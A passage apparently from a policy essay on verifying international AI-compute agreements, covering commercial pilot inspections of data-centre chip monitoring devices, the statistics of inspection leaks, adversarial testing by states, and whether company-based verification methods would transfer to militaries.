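5. A rival's inspectors take over from the ally's.

Commercial pilot projects would provide much of the missing information. Engineers would learn how often the devices break, how much they slow the chips, how many inspectors a large site needs and how often an honest operator fails a test. Companies have enough data centres to produce these figures quickly, and a false alarm at one of them would not cause an international crisis.

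The pilots would be much less informative about leaks. If engineers carried out 1,000 commercial inspections and found no leaks, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.3 per cent per inspection. At 0.3 per cent, an army facing 100 inspections would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak. A company might accept that, but an intelligence agency whose sources could die probably would not. The engineers might also have missed some leaks, since successful spying leaves little evidence.

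These figures apply only to the attackers that the pilots faced. An army might spend a billion dollars to defeat a sensor, but a retailer has no reason to. Governments could ask their own intelligence services to attack the equipment, but a service that found a flaw might keep it secret to use against the rival later. Harack and colleagues suggest contests such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Those would help, though few outsiders have a state's resources.

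Starting with companies could also produce methods that don't work for armies. The easiest way to check a company is to send in an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and pilots of this kind could run for years without producing anything an army could use. A company could instead volunteer to be checked under the limits an army would set. Engineers would then have to check its training run without anyone seeing the data, even though the company would be willing to show it to them. If the method leaked data, the company would lose some trade secrets, but a government could compensate it, and the engineers could fix the flaw before an army relied on the same equipment.
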